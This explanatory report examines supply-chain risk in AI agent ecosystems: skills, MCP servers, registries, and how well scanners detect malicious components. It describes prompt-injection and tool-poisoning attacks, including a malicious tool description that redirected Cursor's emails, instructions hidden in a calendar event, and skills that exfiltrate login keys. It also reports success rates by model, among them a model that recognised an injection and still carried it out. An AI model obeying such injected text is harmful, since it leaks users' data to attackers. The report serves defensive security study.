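# Supply chain risk in AI agent ecosystems: how skills, tools and registries depend on one another

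## What makes up an AI agent's supply chain?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, read the results and act again. Most people who build agents use some instructions, programs and connections that strangers have published, and those parts often depend on further parts. The agent's supply chain is everything it relies on in this way: skills, tools, software packages, outside services, and the registries that distribute them.

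### Agents, tools and MCP servers

A language model on its own produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model lists steps and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email.

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as running a command, reading a file or sending an email. A program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to one of them, including the arguments. The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model can currently see. The model then makes another call or gives its answer. One task can take dozens of these turns, and the user may look at few of them.

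Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom connection that each data source had previously needed. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server advertises each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. The client, on the assistant's side of the connection, selects and calls tools as needed. An email server might offer a tool named "send_email", describe it as sending a message from the user's account, and list recipient, subject and body as its arguments. The model usually has little information besides that description when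 it decides whether to call the tool.

Some MCP servers run on the user's machine, and others run on their makers' computers and respond over the network. The protocol is very widely used. When its current version came out in July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

### Skills and how they load

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. Anthropic announced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. According to *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv et al., 2026), Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor and OpenClaw all load skills.

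Every skill has a main file, SKILL.md, with a short header followed by instructions in plain prose. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only two header fields, a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters covering what the skill does and when to use it. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The format has no dedicated field for the packages or other skills that a skill depends on. The closest is an optional free-text note on compatibility, where an author might write that the skill requires git and internet access.

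Agents load a skill in stages. At startup, an agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md file, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It reads the skill's remaining files only when the task requires them.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for handling PDF documents. When a user's request matches the skill's description, the agent runs a command that prints SKILL.md into its context. SKILL.md refers to a second file with instructions for filling in forms, which the agent also reads before carrying out the request. The skill also contains a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and the agent can run it without reading either the script or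 the PDF into its context.

The design saves a lot of text, but it also means an agent can execute code the model has never read. A user who looked only at the description before installing has seen perhaps 100 tokens of the skill.

A loaded skill has the agent's privileges. If the user once chose "always allow" for a shell command (a command typed to the operating system), a skill can have the agent run that command without a new approval prompt. A skill's author can list approved tools in its header, but Gandhi and colleagues treat that list as only a declaration. The permission settings of the program that runs the agent determine what the agent may do.

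### Registries and their size

A registry is a public catalogue from which people or agents find and install skills, MCP servers or packages. MCP has an official registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Skills have several competing registries but no central one.

Registries have grown fast. By November 2026, SkillsMP, the largest, indexed over 4 million SKILL.md files, and SkillNet had more than 500,000 skills, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Skill-Composer*. ClawHub, the registry of the OpenClaw agent, is far smaller, but researchers have studied it closely. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) counted 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors there in March 2026, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) found 66,157 skills on 20 April. By November the total had passed 85,000. The official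 MCP Registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August, according to Afsar (2026) in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*.

These counts of files and listings overstate the number of distinct, working products. People often copy and rename skills. For MCP servers, Afsar drew 400 at random from those that run locally and come through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. Only 48.8% started, while 13.3% needed credentials and 37.5% failed. Because each server got only one attempt, 48.8% is a lower bound, but a large share of the catalogue evidently doesn't work.

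Skill authors range from hobbyists to the largest technology companies. A July 2026 crawl in *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skill folders in 1,133 public repositories, including official sets from Amazon's cloud business (138 skills), Google (92) and the payments company Stripe. Some repositories only re-host other people's skills. On ClawHub in March, 44.3% of skills contained executable code. The rest were pure prose, with no code for a conventional scanner to check.

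Registries also differ in how they review the skills they list. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, record three automatic scanners on ClawHub, three different ones on a registry called skills.sh, and none on SkillsMP. Chen and colleagues complain that users cannot learn from a marketplace record who published a skill, whether anyone maintains it or what it may do once installed. This is slightly unfair to ClawHub, whose pages show version histories and scan summaries, but a link to a repository is still not enough to establish who is behind a skill.

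### Supply chains before agents

Programmers have dealt with this kind of reliance for decades. A package is a bundle of code that other programs can reuse, and a typical program installs dozens of them from registries such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Packages also use other packages, so if a program needs package A and A needs package B, then B is a transitive dependency of the program. The program's developer relies on B without having chosen it, and perhaps without knowing it exists. A dependency graph represents components as points, with arrows showing which relies on which.

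A flaw found in a published package can receive a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The entry identifies the affected versions, and scanning tools compare a program's packages with the catalogue. To do so, they need an inventory such as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of what a piece of software contains and depends on. SBOM tools build this list mostly from manifests, the files in which programmers declare the packages they need.

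Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, so a later install cannot silently bring in a newer one. A lockfile records all the pinned versions together. Pinning also prevents security fixes from being installed automatically.

A 2018 attack on the npm package event-stream shows why dependencies matter. The package had over 1.5 million downloads a week, and nearly 1,600 other packages depended on it, according to *Compromised npm Package*. A newcomer with the user name right9ctrl made a series of useful contributions, and the original author eventually handed the package over. In September 2018, right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which added a dependency on flatmap-stream, a new package built for the attack. Its two files on GitHub looked harmless, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability*. The malicious code checked whether a package named copay-dash was also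 installed and, if so, tried to steal the bitcoins stored in it.

Later that month right9ctrl published version 4.0.0 without the harmful dependency, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions*. Anyone who checked the newest release would have found it clean, but projects that accepted only 3.x releases kept installing 3.3.6. A user reported the problem on 20 November. Npm's security team learned of it on 26 November and removed the bad versions, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*. Grander and Tal estimate in *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* that there had been about 8 million downloads by then.

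The people whose money was at risk had never heard of flatmap-stream. Most of the developers whose programs included flatmap-stream had not chosen event-stream themselves; another package they used depended on it. Pinning would have helped a project that had already pinned an earlier release, but a project that created its lockfile during those weeks could have locked in the bad one.

Skills raise the same supply chain problems as earlier software but lack most of the routines developed to manage them. A skill can depend on packages, other skills and outside services. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that skill authors have no standard way to declare these dependencies. Evidence of them is scattered across the skill's header, prose and scripts. An SBOM tool that reads manifests will miss an instruction in SKILL.md to install something.

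### Malicious parts, vulnerable parts and prompt injection

A malicious skill, like the flatmap-stream package, contains harmful behaviour that its author put there on purpose, but a skill can be malicious without containing any code. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising data tables whose last written step is to upload the table to an outside address, supposedly for validation.

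A vulnerable skill is one whose author acted in good faith but left a weakness that others can exploit. *Scan Before You Install* gives as one example a command that downloads a script from the internet and runs it without fixing the script's version. The author may have intended a convenient installer, but anyone who gains control of that web address can run code on the user's machine.

The same line of text could appear in a malicious skill or a vulnerable one, so telling them apart means judging intent, and experts don't always agree. When Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, they confirmed 95. The label matters because a registry should remove a malicious skill, while a vulnerable one needs a repair, which its author will probably help with.

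Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which ordinary packages are not. In this attack, someone places text in a web page, email or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and content as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts came from the user. For example, if a legitimate skill tells the agent to look up a web page and run the setup commands it finds there, whoever writes the page decides which commands the agent runs, without having to alter the skill or access the machine.

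### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a developer uses an agent to produce a monthly sales report and has installed a report-writing skill. When the report needs a graph, the agent follows that skill's instructions to fetch and use a charting skill. The charting skill includes a script that installs a plotting package. Separately, the developer has connected an MCP server for email so that the agent can send the finished report to colleagues.

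| Part | Who wrote it | What it can touch | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report-writing skill | A consultant who publishes on a registry | Whatever the agent can: files, commands, network | The registry's scanner, on the day of upload; the developer read the description |
| Charting skill | Someone the developer has never heard of | The same | Nobody; the agent copies it from a public repository |
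| Plotting package | Volunteers, plus the authors of the packages it uses | Files and network, with the developer's own rights | The volunteers themselves |
| Email MCP server | A small company that runs it on its own computers | The developer's mailbox, and any text the agent passes to it | The company; the registry holds only a listing |

The developer chose two of these four parts, the report-writing skill and the email server. The report-writing skill is the root skill, meaning the one a user chooses to install. The charting skill is its direct dependency, and the plotting package is a transitive one. The dependency graph has no arrow connecting the email server to the other three. But the agent has access to all four parts at once, so text that enters through the charting skill can leave by email.

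An agent doing a real task may choose its skills as well as use them. Chen and colleagues took a request for a script that reads sales records from a spreadsheet, totals them by month and draws a bar chart. They had an agent search ClawHub for suitable skills, and it found 11 different ones over three runs. Their own selection method gathered 24 candidates from four marketplaces and selected three, one for cleaning and totalling the data, one for reading the spreadsheet and writing the script, and one for the chart. As they acknowledge, no step of the method accounts for security, and a set drawn from several marketplaces may combine skills that nobody checked against a common standard.

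Anthropic advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source before installing it, starting with the files in its folder and paying particular attention to code dependencies and to instructions that connect the agent to outside network sources. Registries' scanners automate much of that reading. File-level scanning inspects one component's own files without following what the component installs, calls or runs alongside. In the invented case, it would check each row of the table separately, and only the rows that somebody had submitted.

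## What does an agent take on trust when it loads a skill or connects a tool?

When the developer in the sales-report example installs a skill and connects an email server, the agent follows the text of both, lets them use the developer's access and passes data between them. Most of this trust comes from how agents work, so it would remain even if every author were honest and competent.

### Instructions that act like code

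Conventional software such as npm does not act on the text that accompanies a package's code, but an agent that opens the README, the introductory document written for human readers, to learn how the package works may well act on what it reads. Nesbitt (2026), who writes about package management, describes how hidden instructions in a README can redirect an agent's tools or make the agent send data to an outside address. Security tools for packages rarely check READMEs for malicious content.

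An agent acts on the prose in a skill, so a written instruction to upload a table has much the same effect as code that uploads it. Unlike code, though, the instruction may not take effect every time, because a model has to interpret it. The result may differ between models, or between runs of the same model, so a developer who tries a skill once and sees nothing odd has learned little about what it may do.

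### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

When an agent runs a skill's script outside a sandbox, the operating system treats it like any other program started from the developer's account. The charting script can open every file the developer can, including saved passwords it doesn't need to draw a chart. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". In their example, a Unix program requests a file by giving the system only the file's name. The system checks which account the program runs under and then opens the file or refuses. The program doesn't specify which permission to use, or on whose behalf.

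An agent's authority also extends to outside accounts. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious MCP server found in real use was an npm package impersonating the email service Postmark. Agents gave the package emails to send, so it could blind-copy the attacker on every one without breaking into anything.

Ambient authority causes particular trouble in a program that works for more than one party. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) dates it to 1977. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler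 open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to keep the two authorities separate. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler permission to write in that directory.

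An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts with the developer's authority but also takes direction from skills, tool descriptions and web pages. Hardy's point about timing applies too. A skill that quotes customers' messages in a report can't leak much while the agent has no way to send anything. Once the developer connects an email server, an instruction hidden in one of those messages could make the agent email data out, even though nobody has changed the skill.

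Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A user of the compiler would have had to pass it a capability for the output file, and would have had none for the billing file. Semgrep proposes capabilities for agents too. They could confine a charting script to the files someone gave it. They would help less with the agent itself, because the language model's use of each capability would still depend partly on text that strangers wrote. An agent with a capability to send email from the developer's account could still email the wrong person unless the capability also fixed the recipient.

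### Declared tools and enforced permissions

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the "allowed-tools" field in a skill's header determines which tools skip the approval prompt, but the agent can still use all the others, according to Claude with Skills, a third-party tutorial. If the field lists only tools for reading and searching files, a user might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the skill can do nothing else. An entry can also cover every command of git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, including one that uploads the project to another computer.

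So in that agent, the list can only loosen the controls on a skill, which is why SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* counts it among the threats from an untrusted skill. Gandhi and colleagues treat such lists only as declarations. They record a mismatch when a skill uses a tool it did not declare, but they do not treat the use as unauthorised for that reason alone.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can attach annotations to their tools. Four of these are yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes could destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside its own environment. Each hint defaults to the riskier answer, so a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. But a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as MCP's maintainers acknowledged in March 2026. Clients must therefore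 distrust annotations from servers they don't trust.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. One partial answer is that a company can rely on the annotations of servers it runs itself. But according to the maintainers, most clients don't distinguish these servers from others and trust any server that has been installed.

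### The agent chooses the tool and writes the call

In an ordinary program, a developer chooses which function to call, writes the call and can test it before release. In an agent, the model chooses and writes the call during the task, using the descriptions it has been given. Even a tool's name can mislead it. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), names should be unique within one server, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search". Clients should tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix, but shouldn't rely on the server's own name, because two servers may share that too. Nesbitt, working from scenarios collected by the security foundation OWASP, describes an agent that picks a malicious tool named "report" instead of the legitimate "report_finance", which sends financial queries to the wrong tool.

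The model also writes the arguments for tool calls, so anyone whose text it has read may have influenced them. MCP servers nonetheless treat the arguments as coming from an authorised application that has vetted them, as Mohiuddin points out in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. Whoever wrote an email server might assume that the application's developer chose each recipient, when the address came from a customer's message. The risk is greater if the argument is a shell command, since an attacker may then be able to run code on the machine.

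Agents also choose packages. Nesbitt describes how coding agents automatically installed a poisoned npm release of the build tool nx, which stole login keys and access tokens. Nobody was watching these installs, whereas a developer installing the same release by hand might have noticed something odd in the output.

### Everything the agent reads shares one context

A tool's result stays in the model's context, where it can affect every later step, so any email the agent fetches could carry a prompt injection. The specification recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model, but a format check can't determine whether the model will treat a sentence in an email as an instruction.

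The protocol's maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers put malicious instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent was connected to a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. Neither had to be malicious for the attack to work, because the instructions came from whoever wrote the event.

When a client connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools and adds their descriptions to the model's context, so the server can influence the model before the agent calls any of those tools. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) named attacks that exploit this timing "line jumping".

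When an agent is connected to several servers, it reads all their descriptions together. The protocol does not isolate servers from one another by default, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems. One server's description can therefore change how the agent uses another server's tool, for example by making it add a hidden recipient to every email. The first server never calls the email tool, and someone inspecting the email server's files would find nothing wrong.

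Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) showed that one tool's description can change how an agent uses another tool. The researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server that offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false guidance about how to send email. Cursor then sent messages to an address the researchers had chosen, even when the user had specified a different recipient. In a separate experiment, Cursor asked the user to confirm a tool call whose arguments included a stolen key, but the confirmation dialog did not show the key. Both experiments used only Cursor, and the notification does not estimate how often the attack would work.

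### How often poisoned descriptions succeed

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, provided such estimates from tests run in July 2026. They tested eleven frameworks (software libraries that run an agent's loop and connect the model to its tools) and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. They tested each with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. The agent could use a legitimate server for files and web requests, and a malicious server that carried the attack, usually in a tool description. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's working folder, gave the agent a harmless task and recorded anything that reached a web server they controlled.

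The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 trials that produced a verdict, with three outcomes counted as success. The secret verifiably reached the researchers' server in 255 trials, or 2.8%. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret, and in 1,371 it made a call the attacker wanted without any recorded contact. The 2.8% figure may understate the danger, because in 1,067 of those 1,371 trials the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The researchers had built these tools to log the call and send nothing, but a real attacker's tool could have kept whatever it received.

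Success rates depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer, as the two Mistral models show. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten trials, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and still carried out the instruction. The lowest failure rates may understate how vulnerable the models are, because the scenarios draw heavily on published techniques and some models may have encountered similar attacks in training. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, about one trial in fifteen gave a different result, so the effect of instructions written in prose is harder to predict than that of code.

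Frameworks made much less difference. Nine of the twelve configurations had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the researchers found no framework whose code checked descriptions for instructions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block 14 scenarios. AG2's rate was only 4.6%, mainly because it rarely completed the outgoing calls. The model still requested those calls, so Shaikh and Montaruli advise against treating AG2 as hardened.

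### What maintainers and framework developers have changed

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol stopped servers from sending the client requests of their own, including requests for the client's model to generate text. A server that needs more information must now request it in its reply to a client's request. The current specification also forbids servers from varying their tool lists between connections, but a malicious server could still break this rule and show a scanner a clean list.

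Neither change affects how a description reaches the model's context, and human approval of tool calls remains a recommendation. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* (Kanellopoulos) quotes the November 2025 specification's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". In March 2026 the maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking trust and sensitivity. Annotations could help a client decide when to ask for approval, but they can't make a model resist an injected instruction.

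Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of related weaknesses to four organisations, all of which declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. The team behind MCP's development kit answered that the application running the agent should review tool calls. LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that its library passes on information exactly as received and "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft argued that anyone attacking its AutoGen framework this way would already have to control the MCP server, and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. Deepset, the maker of the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers themselves, though it agreed to clarify its documentation.

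Microsoft's answer is reasonable for a company that connects only servers it wrote, but much weaker for a developer who picks a server from a public registry, where the attacker may be the person who published it. LangChain has a point too, since a library can't easily tell a harmful description from a useful one. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for descriptions that caught 20 of their 45 scenarios but also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend a different file reader. Honest authors often mention neighbouring tools, so a filter can't treat every mention as an attack.

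### Approving the parts and approving the transfers

Suppose the developer lets the agent read the sales folder and send email. The charting skill instructs it to attach the raw data "so that colleagues can check the graph", and the raw data includes customers' names and addresses. Reading the file and sending the email are both permitted. The developer never agreed to send customer details to everyone on the list, but the permission settings contain no rule about combining the two actions.

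Gandhi and colleagues explicitly assume in their security model that approving two skills does not authorise every transfer of data between them, and that a transfer that goes beyond the user's instructions is unauthorised even if each call complies with the settings. That seems right, but checking whether a transfer goes beyond those instructions is hard to automate, because the user's intentions may appear only in a short request such as "send the monthly report". Gandhi and colleagues also do not assume that anyone has reviewed the installed skills together, since users collect them from different authors at different times.

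The protocol's maintainers take a similar view of tools. They argue that the risk of an email search tool, for example, depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. Researchers have since measured the harm that harmless-looking combinations can cause.

### Packages, servers and skills compared

| | Package | MCP server | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invokes it | Usually code that a developer wrote | The model, after reading tool descriptions | The model, when a task matches the description, or the user |
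| What its author declares | Name, version and required packages | Tool names, descriptions and input formats; optional behaviour hints | Name and description; optional compatibility note and tool list |
| What other software enforces | Exact versions, if the project uses a lockfile; the user account's limits | The client's approval rules and the limits of any account it uses | The agent's permission settings and any sandbox |
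| What can change without notice | Versions that nobody pinned | The tool list and descriptions, plus the code if the server is remote | Web pages and unpinned packages that it fetches when it runs |

A package's declarations are mostly facts that other software can use, such as a version number that an installer can match. Skills and MCP servers rely much more on plain-language descriptions, which a model interprets and no installer can verify. The last row matters because a component can change after the user has approved it. SafeDep gives the example of a harmless script that downloads the latest version of a package each time it runs, so the package's owner can add malicious code after the review.

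### How far approvals and sandboxes help

Defenders of the current design can reply that this trust has limits. The client can ask the user before a call goes ahead, and a sandbox can restrict which files and network addresses the agent's programs may reach. The sandbox is more dependable because its restrictions hold regardless of what a skill's instructions lead the model to do. If it blocks access to the developer's login keys, for example, a charting script can't read them. The protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

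Approval prompts only help if someone reads them. Developers of autonomous agents often regard prompts as friction, according to the maintainers, and a standing permission removes them. Anthropic's kit for building agents lets a developer write a function that vets tool calls, but the kit approves most calls to tools on the allowed list without running that function. When a prompt appears, it may not show what led the agent to make the call. The framework Agno can ask for confirmation before a tool runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli note that it does not inspect the description that led to the call. A user asked to approve an email to a plausible address has little reason to refuse.

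A sandbox also has to allow whatever the task requires. For the sales report, the agent must be able to read the sales data and send email, and those two permissions are enough to leak the data. A sandbox on the developer's laptop cannot control a remote email server either. If that server copies each message to a stranger, as the fake Postmark package did, the copying happens on someone else's computer after the agent has made a call the developer approved.

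## What can scanning a single component find, and why do scanners disagree?

A developer who doubts the charting skill can run a scanner on its folder before the agent loads it, and some registries scan every upload. Scanners examine different things, so a clean result from one can mean much less than a clean result from another.

### How scanners work

The oldest method compares files with known malware. VirusTotal, a Google service, runs about 70 antivirus engines over a skill's files and checks the reputation of web addresses (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). A match is strong evidence because someone has already identified that particular program or address as harmful. This method may miss new malware, and it will not detect a written instruction to upload a sales table.

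Pattern rules search text and code for risky constructions, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. They are fast, give the same result every time and identify the line that triggered them, but they take little account of context. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged an ordinary Python text-search function as code injection because its rule matched anything named "compile". The maintainers of a skill library for researchers, described in *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), list another systematic false alarm, which occurs when a skill reads its own API key (a password for an online service) and calls the service that issued it. Almost any skill that uses a paid service has to do this.

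Other scanners trace data from one operation to the next. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that first lists a skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a file or contacting a server. It then works out which file or address each operation uses and links the operations that pass data to one another. In the paper's example, a skill for troubleshooting servers contains a SKILL.md file with instructions for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a configuration file with a command that copies cloud login details into the bundle, and a script that uploads it. Each step looks like normal troubleshooting, but the trace shows the login details leaving the machine. The method works less well when the harm lies in persuasion, for instance when the documentation is written to persuade users to download something from another site.

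A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit its stated purpose. This is the most direct way to find a malicious skill that contains no code. But the model may also flag a legitimate skill that needs to run commands or handle passwords, and text in the skill can mislead it. The amount of text the model reads also affects what it catches. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) had one model judge skills twice, first from the full text and then from only the five passages that drew the most attention from a smaller model. Of 82 confirmed malicious skills that posed as ordinary tools, the model caught 37 from the full text and 68 from the selected passages. The 82 came from skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged, so nobody knows how many both missed.

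A sandbox runs a skill in isolation and records what happens. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that SkillDetonate, a sandbox from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, caught 97% of attacks in a synthetic test and 87% of real malicious skills, with false alarms on about 2% of harmless ones. Testing each skill took about two and a half minutes, several times longer than reading its files. Because a sandbox records only what the agent does, it also misses any harmful instruction that the agent happens to skip.

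Malicious skills that their authors have disguised often pass the scanners that run at installation.

### What researchers have confirmed

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, in January 2026. They used pattern rules and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a sandbox containing fake keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected.

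Those 157 skills contained 632 malicious elements. SKILL.md files held 84.2% of them and scripts only 8.5%, with the rest in configuration files and elsewhere. A scanner that inspects only code would therefore have missed most of them. However, a single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from one template that imitated well-known brands. That publisher accounted for 58.5% of the elements, so the 84.2% figure partly reflects one attacker's habits.

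The true number of malicious skills in the collection could be higher or lower than 157. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. If all such skills were malicious, the total would be around 4,000, or 4% of the collection. That seems too high, because they also found that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not labelled malicious were harmless tools, such as password managers. The number could also be lower than 157, because Yang and colleagues could confirm only 95 of a set of 157 labelled skills, which were very probably the same ones.

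Two larger scans also found malicious skills at rates well below 1%. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious (0.27%), of which 230 were on ClawHub. Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills, reviewed 359 flagged ones and confirmed 131 as malicious (0.10%). Their two reviewers could not agree on another 121, and 80 were security-testing tools that attack neither the agent nor its user. Both rates are minimums because the researchers did not review all the skills their tools had passed.

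### Malice, weakness and pattern matches

Other studies report much higher figures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found potential vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. It drew on the same two registries as Liu and colleagues, and four researchers worked on both studies, so the gap between 26.1% and 0.16% comes mostly from what each study counted.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, shows the same effect within one set of skills. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in February, found an issue of some kind in 36.8% and a critical one in 13.4%, and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. The 1.9% is still high compared with the other confirmed rates, probably because ClawHavoc, a campaign of mass malicious uploads, was then targeting ClawHub.

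| Study | Skills | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Flagged, then confirmed malicious by reviewers | 131 (0.10%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | Flagged, then confirmed malicious by reviewers | 400 (0.27%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious by reviewers | 76 (1.9%) |
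| The same | 3,984 | At least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Potential vulnerabilities | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | At least one issue of any severity | 1,467 (36.8%) |

A pattern match may indicate malice, a weakness or neither. Snyk's scanner flagged 17.7% of ClawHub skills for processing content from outside sources and 8.7% for having direct access to money, which a skill needs to review someone's subscriptions. Yet the 1,467 figure has circulated as a count of malware, and Wang and colleagues cite it as "1,467 malicious payloads". Studies that confirmed coding flaws in skills by hand provide stronger evidence of weakness.

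In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether flagged skills still look suspicious when compared with the rest of their project. For 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged, they had a model compare the skill with the documentation and code in its GitHub repository. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign.

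This is good evidence that many alarms have an innocent explanation, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 cases are harmless. The model received only excerpts of each repository, and a careful attacker could write a project to match the skill. The comparison also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository to check, although it hosted more than half of the malicious skills that Wang and colleagues confirmed.

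### How often scanners agree

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared three scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. The scanners were VirusTotal, a static analysis scanner that applies pattern rules to the text and code, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with a language model to assess a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. The researchers counted any result of "suspicious" or "malicious" as a flag.

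VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills, static analysis 6.57% and SkillSpector 48.71%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged 468, or 0.69% of the registry.

Scanners that flagged skills at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when two scanners agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, and it equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). VirusTotal and SkillSpector agreed on 53.3% of skills, compared with 51.1% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.022 ÷ 0.489, or 0.045.

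| Pair of scanners | Skills both flagged | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 0.054 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.045 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.082 |

Different thresholds explain part of the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged so many skills that even if it had flagged everything VirusTotal did, the two would have agreed on only 16% of the skills that either one flagged. Thresholds can't explain the low overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis, though. Those two flagged similar numbers of skills and could have agreed on up to 85% of the skills that either one flagged, but they agreed on 6.5%.

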